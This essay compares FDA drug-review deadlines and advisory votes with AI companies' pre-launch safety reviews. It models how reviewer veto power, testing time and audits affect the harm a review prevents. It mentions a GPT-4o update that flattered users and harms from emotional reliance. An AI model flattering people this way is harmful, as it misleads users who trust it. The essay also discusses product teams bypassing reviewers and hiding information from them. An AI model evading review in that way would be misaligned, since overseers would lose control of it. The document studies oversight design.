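Drugs approved in these rushes later had more reported adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that the December drugs were more complicated, or that companies timed their applications to get a lax December review. They roughly estimate that hurried reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they couldn't measure how many patients the same drugs helped. The study is a working paper. Popular drugs also attract more reports because more people take them, though the economists say they controlled for use in some of the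 American data.

According to the paper, hurried regulators don't simply reject more drugs, because everyone can see how many drugs an agency has approved, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to show up. Executives with a launch date face much the same imbalance, and they also have a product to sell.

The economists suggest requiring regulators to spread their approvals more evenly over the year, or putting some drugs approved in a busy period into a "holding tank" for a second review before they go on sale. An AI company could adopt the second idea fairly easily by giving a model to a small group of users while testers check the results of a hurried week of testing. OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6 looked a little like this, although the government had asked for it.

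### How often the FDA follows advice

Before some decisions, the FDA convenes an advisory committee made up mostly of outside experts. The law requires the committee's meetings to be open to the public. The committee discusses the evidence and usually votes, but the FDA doesn't have to follow the vote.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. Most of these (271) concerned the first approval of a product, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The FDA's final action went against the committee's recommendation in 22 per cent of cases. In three-quarters of those, the committee was favourable and the FDA was more restrictive. In the other quarter, roughly 20 meetings in eight years, the FDA was more permissive than the committee.

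When the FDA and its advisers disagreed, the FDA was less likely to approve a product, but it was also less likely to take a safety measure such as adding a warning. So "restrictive" doesn't quite mean "cautious" here. The FDA may find doing nothing easier to defend.

Disagreement was more common when the committee itself was divided. Media coverage, speeches by members of the public, and advisers' conflicts of interest made no measurable difference.

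The relevant cases for AI launches are those where reviewers said no. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examines votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. Committees voted against a drug's first approval 66 times. A year later, the FDA had approved 8 of those drugs, or 12 per cent.

By November 2022, the FDA had approved 20 of the 60 drugs whose latest advisory vote was negative. That makes the agency look more permissive than Zhang and colleagues found, but much of the difference comes from allowing more time for approval. The median approved drug took 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. That is long enough for a company to run another trial, so many of these approvals probably didn't meaningfully overrule the committee. However, the FDA rarely called the advisers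 back to look at the new evidence.

A few cases closely resemble the argument over GPT-4o because FDA advisers were asking for more time. They voted to delay approval of two drugs, selinexor and olaparib, until clinical trial results were available, but the FDA approved both before then. Advisers also wanted to defer approval of a new breast cancer use for pembrolizumab, a drug already on the market, and in that case the FDA waited for the trial.

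Overall, Daval and colleagues found that 88 per cent of the FDA's actions matched its committees' votes. This doesn't mean the votes caused the actions. Advisers may persuade the agency, or they may just be good at guessing what it would have done anyway. The FDA could also arrange a committee to favour the decision it wants.

The agency can also choose not to consult a committee. The number of committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. An earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that over half of new drugs went to a committee before approval in 2010, but only 6 per cent did in 2021. A high rate of agreement between the agency and its committees is less reassuring if the agency chooses which questions to ask them. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo was also about whether to seek a review.

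### Aducanumab

In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's treatment, after its advisory committee voted almost unanimously against it. The drug received accelerated approval, a faster route to market. Citeline's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions An Increasingly Rare Event* describes "shock and outrage in some circles", which it attributes partly to the FDA's disagreement with its advisers.

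To Daval and colleagues, the affair shows how an agency can damage its reputation by overruling its advisers without adequately explaining why. The case was unusual, and Citeline reports that a later study found only six approvals in six years that followed a negative vote.

The advisers couldn't stop the approval, but they made it damaging for the FDA because the vote was public, and anyone could see that the agency had gone against nearly the whole committee. If OpenAI's chief executive rejected the SAG's advice, the public would probably find out only through a leak.

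### Why OpenAI's reviewers are in a weaker position

The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, so its deadlines squeeze a reviewer whose decision is binding. A reviewer there who runs out of time can miss the deadline, at some cost to the agency, or turn the application down and send the work back to the company. The testers of GPT-4o had neither option. If deadlines affect reviewers as powerful as the FDA's, it seems likely that they affect weaker ones at least as much, but the drug studies can't show this directly. (Whether binding power would have changed the outcomes at AI companies is a separate argument.)

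The FDA also gets its full six or ten months when a company submits its application late, because the deadline for its answer moves back by the same amount. OpenAI instead fixed the date when the review had to end, so any delay by the developers left the testers less time. An AI company could fix the length of the review, as the FDA does, without giving its reviewers any new powers.

The figures on advice apply less well to OpenAI. The FDA's advisers report to a regulator that earns nothing from drug sales, while the SAG advises the company that sells the product. In the years Zhang and colleagues studied, the FDA was also usually more cautious than its advisers when they disagreed. OpenAI's leaders may not follow their reviewers' advice at the FDA's rate of about 88 per cent. They might follow it more often, perhaps because reviewers who know what the leaders want tend to recommend it. OpenAI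 doesn't publish a record of the SAG's recommendations and the leadership's decisions on them, so outsiders can't calculate the rate.

Researchers could study drug deadlines only because doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected reactions after approval, and the FDA records warnings and withdrawals. Carpenter and colleagues found that each safety withdrawal was associated with about 29,700 additional reports linked to a death. They treat that number as only suggestive, since many reactions go unreported and a report doesn't prove that the drug caused the reaction.

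Most harms from AI go uncounted, and those attributed to GPT-4o became known largely through lawsuits. Better counting would help, but it would also have to record which version of GPT-4o each person was using, because OpenAI kept updating the model after its launch. Drug researchers don't have this problem, since a drug's molecule stays the same after approval.

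## Would binding power have changed these outcomes?

OpenAI's reviewers could mostly only advise, and the launches mostly went ahead. A veto would let them enforce their findings, but it doesn't directly help when the model never reaches the reviewers or when they run out of time to find the fault.

### A simple formula

The harm that a review can be expected to prevent depends on five things:

Expected harm avoided = p × H × r × d × b

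Here p is the chance that an AI model has a serious fault, and H is the harm the fault would do if the model reached the public. For the review, r is the chance that the release goes to the reviewers, d is the chance that they find the fault, and b is the chance that their finding stops the launch.

Suppose one model in twenty has a serious fault, and such a fault would do 100 units of harm, so p × H = 5. These figures and the values of r, d and b below are invented.

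| Kind of review | r | d | b | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Binding | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 4 |
| Binding, with half the detection | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Bypassed | 0 | any | any | 0 |

In this example, giving the reviewers a veto doubles the harm avoided. But a veto prevents no more harm than advice if the reviewers become half as likely to find the fault, and it prevents none if nobody sends them the model.

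A veto also adds less the more often executives already listen to warnings. If a warning stops the launch half the time, a veto doubles the benefit. If a warning already stops the launch 88 per cent of the time, roughly the rate for the FDA's advisers, a veto increases the benefit by only about 14 per cent.

The formula leaves out false alarms, which are the best reason to let executives overrule reviewers. Suppose reviewers also object to one sound model in ten. Out of 100 launches, they would object to four of the five faulty models and nine or ten sound ones. If executives would otherwise ignore half of these objections at random, a veto would stop two more faulty models and needlessly delay about five more sound ones.

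A veto is worth having if a delay costs a few weeks' sales and a fault could kill people, but not if the faults are minor. Executives who could tell real alarms from false ones would do better than a veto, but they also have launch dates to meet, which gives them a reason to dismiss real alarms.

### Applying it to the cases

If the allegation about the Indian test is true, Microsoft put GPT-4 in front of users without sending the launch to the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), so it didn't matter how good the DSB's reviewers were or whether Microsoft had to obey them. According to OpenAI, the DSB's approval was already binding, so this case is poor evidence for giving reviewers more formal power.

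In a similar case in 2022, Axon, the company that makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its outside ethics board. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned, according to *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023). A veto would have helped the board only if Axon had also been required to consult it.

GPT-4o's week of testing was mainly a failure to detect problems in time. Because there was a fallback plan, a clear finding might well have changed what the public got. But the disputed persuasion result came after the launch, so a reviewer with a veto the day before would have had nothing alarming to cite.

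OpenAI launched the flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025 despite expert testers' doubts. Giving the testers a veto might not have stopped it, because their doubts were vague and some would probably have approved the update if asked to approve or block it. A rule that any such doubt triggers another week of testing would have suited this case better than a veto.

The emails about monitoring in 2026 are the best case for binding power, because the warning was specific and the executives put the schedule first. Someone with authority over the tests could have insisted on better monitoring, whether or not that would have prevented the later attack. But that authority would have had to cover internal testing, because a power to block launches doesn't apply when no launch is pending.

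### When one factor changes another

The variables r, d and b are not independent, although the calculation so far has treated them that way. A reviewer whose signature the company needs can refuse to sign until the tests are finished. If GPT-4o's launch had required the Preparedness team's approval, OpenAI's leaders would have had to ask the team how long it needed and then choose a date.

This could make a veto much more valuable than it first appears. Suppose a hurried advisory review has d = 0.5 and b = 0.5, so it avoids 1.25 units of harm. If a veto also gives the testers enough time to raise d to 0.8, the review avoids 4 units, more than three times as much. Extra testing time seems the most likely way binding power would have changed the outcome for GPT-4o. OpenAI would have launched later and might have settled the question about persuasion first.

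But requiring someone's signature also puts more pressure on that person to sign. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes a structural conflict of interest at AI companies, in which safety teams come under pressure to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. A tester whose manager wants the launch may sign after a week anyway. The company could then truthfully say that its safety team had approved the model, which is arguably worse than an advisory review that everyone knows was rushed.

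A strict reviewer also gives product teams a reason to avoid review. They can call a launch a minor update, call a trial in one country an experiment, or find a lawyer who thinks the rule doesn't apply. If a veto raises b from 0.5 to 1 but teams then bypass review for half of all releases, the harm avoided falls back to 2.

Teams that submit their models can still keep information from the reviewers. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company can withhold or misrepresent facts, supply them late, or bury them in long documents. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels that leave no record. Each of these lowers d, and people have more reason to do them when the reviewer can stop the launch.

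A review board's structure can force much the same choice. An internal board gets information easily because its members know their colleagues and how the company works, but Schuett and colleagues think it very difficult, if not impossible, to make its decisions legally binding. A company can bind itself to an external board by contract, but that board will find it harder to learn what is going on. The two rows of the table that both come to 2 could describe these two boards.

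Replacing advice with a veto is worthwhile unless r × d falls by at least the share of warnings that executives used to ignore. If they ignored half, r × d would have to fall by half to cancel the gain. If they ignored 12 per cent, a fall of 12 per cent would be enough. Binding power is therefore most useful at a company that routinely overrules its reviewers, but such a company is also the most likely to look for ways around them.

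There is little evidence about how large these effects are. Schuett and colleagues judge that boards with legally binding powers are probably more effective, but they found only one company ethics board with such powers, Meta's Oversight Board. It rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, which is very different from deciding whether to release an AI model.

### The case for binding approval

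The argument for a veto is that somebody will eventually find a serious fault just before a valuable launch, and executives who are free to ignore the finding will be tempted to do so. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) makes a strong version of this argument about military uses of AI. It maintains that restraint in fields such as nuclear non-proliferation, bioethics and labour rights has required the authority to say no, and that seeing what is happening has not been enough.

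This supports the case for a veto on launches only by analogy. A treaty that restrains governments is very different from a committee that restrains its own employer, and the paper does not measure what a veto achieves.

Schuett and colleagues describe how a veto could work at an AI company. The company signs a contract with a separate body to review its releases. The contract can set penalties for ignoring a decision and can say when the company may override one, for instance if its directors vote to do so by the same majority as the reviewers. Even then, the reviewers can't physically stop a launch. The worst legal consequence is that the company has to pay for breaking the contract, so a company willing to pay might launch despite a "binding" decision.

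The effect of binding power depends partly on procedure. Schuett and colleagues note that a board may be unable to decide anything if it needs a large majority or many members present. Such a deadlock would block a launch that needs the board's approval, but would allow one that goes ahead unless the board votes to stop it.

Opponents of a veto can argue that advice sometimes works without one. A board can publish its decisions, members can resign in protest, and employees with scarce skills can threaten to leave. According to Brundage and colleagues, government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems that developers fixed before release, although the testers had no general power to forbid a launch. But a problem that would delay a launch by a month is a better test of advice than one a company can fix quickly.

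### The case for outside audit

Some researchers put more weight on finding out what companies do than on giving anyone a veto. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine AI companies closely, with access to confidential material such as governance records and staff interviews. They think public disclosure alone isn't enough, since many important details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret.

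They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It would give auditors deeper access and make them less reliant on the companies' own statements. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to audit at the top two levels.

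This kind of audit would suit the disputes about OpenAI and Microsoft well. Auditors with access to the DSB's records could have counted the GPT-4 enhancements it approved, and auditors at Microsoft could have checked which model was running in India. Both checks would have examined r, which auditors can determine from records without deep knowledge of AI.

Homewood and colleagues suggest a narrower check, in which an outside firm reviews whether a company follows its own safety framework. They cite research finding that people perform better when they expect an audit, and that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. OpenAI's first framework said it would test models after training them for misuse. In 2025, an outside firm might have asked why OpenAI was apparently not doing this with its newest models.

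An obvious objection to audits is that they don't stop a launch. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways a company could respond to failing a review: carry on regardless, delay certain launches until it has fixed a few key areas, or delay them until it has fixed everything. Even their most comprehensive package includes only the second option, because they worry that staff under pressure to launch would make inadequate fixes and that employees who found the reviews too demanding would stop supporting them. These concerns are reasonable, but an executive would give roughly the same reasons for ignoring a safety team.

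An audit firm may be too generous to a large client it wants to keep, especially if it also sells that client other services. Vague commitments are also hard to audit. Homewood and colleagues give OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework as an example because it described its thresholds as speculative. An auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI followed its procedure in rating GPT-4o "medium" without learning whether the rating was right.

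Auditors can also leak confidential information. In the best-known case Homewood and colleagues describe, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a security compliance review and later used it to access data belonging to the bank Capital One. An AI company therefore has a fair reason to limit what outsiders see, but it could use the same reason to hide an embarrassing launch.

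### Auditors inside the company

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, recommends internal auditing, which most listed companies already use. Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board of directors. They tell the directors how far to trust the people who run the safety tests.

This addresses the problem OpenAI's directors had in 2022 and 2023, when they depended on Sam Altman for information about safety approvals. Schuett cites the crisis over Altman's dismissal as a cautionary example, though he admits it is hard to tell whether internal auditors would have made a difference. They probably would have in the case of the false count of GPT-4 enhancements, because checking an executive's statements against a committee's decisions is ordinary audit work.

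*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of audit. One would check the tests of the model itself, which bears on d. The other would check who may approve a release and who may override a warning, which bears on r and b. The second kind is cheaper and less disruptive, since it relies mostly on interviews and documents.

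They also suggest a quick, unscheduled audit when something goes wrong, such as a launch without the required safety sign-off. The audit takes six to eight weeks, so one started when a user complained about Bing's chatbot in late November 2022 could have finished by late January, before the wider launch in February. But OpenAI's auditors would have needed Microsoft's permission to look.

A quick audit would take six to eight weeks. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so the audit would last about 40 to 50 per cent of the time between launches. It could find that a company had skipped a review, but often only after the company had released the model to the public.

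Good written rules can also hide poor practice. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had lists of risks and written policies for handling incidents, but it failed to patch weaknesses it knew about. Schuett adds that senior managers often find informal ways to influence supposedly independent auditors, and that companies in a hurry to launch may rush the audits too. The audits would then have the same problem as GPT-4o's week of testing.

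### Were these models too safe to matter?

A defender of OpenAI could accept most of this and say that the reviews were light because the risks were small. GPT-4o scored low on most of its catastrophic-risk tests, and even Rosie Campbell, who criticised the Indian test, didn't think GPT-4 was very dangerous. If p × H is 0.05 instead of 5, a veto in the first example prevents only 0.02 more units of harm, and the delay it causes could easily outweigh that benefit.

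Brundage and colleagues, who want much stricter scrutiny overall, think the standard of analysis should rise with what the systems can do. This is sensible, because a company that tested every small update as thoroughly as a potential weapon would waste its testers' time.

The usual reply is that nobody knows how dangerous a model is until someone has tested it. Schuett lists this among the main problems of governing advanced AI, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and may go unnoticed until long after release. This is true but somewhat overstated for GPT-4o, because OpenAI had already tested an earlier version and a few more weeks of training were unlikely to change the model completely.

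A better reply is that the defence applies only to the dangers OpenAI was measuring. d was about zero for emotional reliance, however long the catastrophic-risk tests lasted. A week may have been proportionate for checking whether GPT-4o could help build a weapon, but that doesn't show that the review as a whole was proportionate to the product.

Low risk also doesn't excuse running the Indian test without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. The board's capability threshold already exempted weaker models, and GPT-4 was above it. If the two companies thought a small trial needed less scrutiny than a worldwide launch, they could have written a faster procedure for trials.

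### Does precedent matter before the danger is real?

Campbell objected to the precedent, since a company that skips reviews of fairly harmless models may go on to skip them for dangerous ones.

Suppose d is 0.8 and b is 0.5. Skipping one review of a harmless model, with p × H = 0.05, then reduces protection by 0.02 units today. If skipping it also makes people 10 percentage points less likely to submit a dangerous model for review later, with p × H = 5, protection falls by another 0.2 units, ten times as much. Even a small effect on habits could therefore matter more than the immediate risk.

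However, nobody has measured that effect. Brundage and colleagues argue that early norms about access, testing and disclosure can act as "soft law" and shape what later regulation can realistically demand. They also observe that in many industries serious oversight began only after a disaster, so good early norms may not be enough to produce it.

Strict review of harmless models can also set a bad precedent, because staff who spend weeks on reviews that never find anything may come to see them as a formality. Gomez and colleagues similarly note that audits can wear people out if they happen too often.

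OpenAI's later record fits both views. It slowed the release of Astra in 2026 when it thought the model might be critically dangerous, so the hurried week in 2024 didn't lead it to rush every later release. But in the same year its executives prioritized a release date over a warning about monitoring. Precedent seems a good reason to give a low-risk model a short review rather than none, but a weaker reason to insist on a long one.

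### Which remedy for which failure?

| Failure | Factor | Remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team launches without review | r | Technical release lock | Doesn't cover a partner's servers unless the partner installs it |
| A partner launches without approval | r | Contract terms between the companies | One partner has to be willing to enforce them |
| Testers run out of time | d | Minimum test period | Doesn't help with dangers that nobody tests for |
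| Executives ignore a finding | b | Direct reporting to directors who can halt a launch | The directors may not act |
| Breaking the rules pays | r and b | Penalties | The company may expect not to get caught |

A release lock is software that keeps a model from the public until a reviewer has approved that exact version. It stops people who forget the rule as well as those who want to ignore it, and it would prevent a company from testing one checkpoint and releasing another. Companies would need a way to override the lock for urgent repairs, and the software should report every override to somebody outside the product team. A lock wouldn't have stopped the flattering update to GPT-4o, since OpenAI's decision-makers had approved it.

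OpenAI couldn't have locked Microsoft out of GPT-4 in India, because Microsoft had its own copy of the model, so that case called for better contract terms. The companies could have stated that a trial on members of the public counts as a deployment, required notice before any trial, and given each other the right to inspect records. They could also have set a penalty for launching without approval. OpenAI might not have collected it, because it depended on Microsoft for computing power. An outside arbitrator with the power to impose the penalty might have been more credible.

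A minimum test period would have helped most with GPT-4o. It should start when testers receive the final version, much as the FDA's review period starts when a company applies. With a four-week minimum, OpenAI would have had to finish the model by mid-April or give up launching the day before Google's conference. Schuett also wants auditors to have enough time, and expects them to face pressure to hurry. A fixed minimum would at least spare individual testers from having to ask for more time. But a single period for every release would be impractical for a company that updates its products every few weeks, and setting different periods for large and small releases would tempt the company to classify more releases as small.

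When warnings are ignored, direct reporting would let reviewers take their findings to the board without going through the chief executive. Schuett also suggests that internal auditors could pass employees' complaints to the board. The two employees who emailed executives about monitoring could then have reached people with the power to halt a release. Reaching the board would not have guaranteed action, because OpenAI staff reportedly warned both the board and the company's leaders about other security problems for years.

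Penalties reduce the incentive to break the rules only if they are large enough. California limits fines to $1 million per violation, so a company that thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught (another invented figure) expects to pay at most $100,000 per violation. That is trivial compared with the value of launching a major product before a competitor does. Regular audits would make the same fine a stronger deterrent by raising the chance of getting caught.
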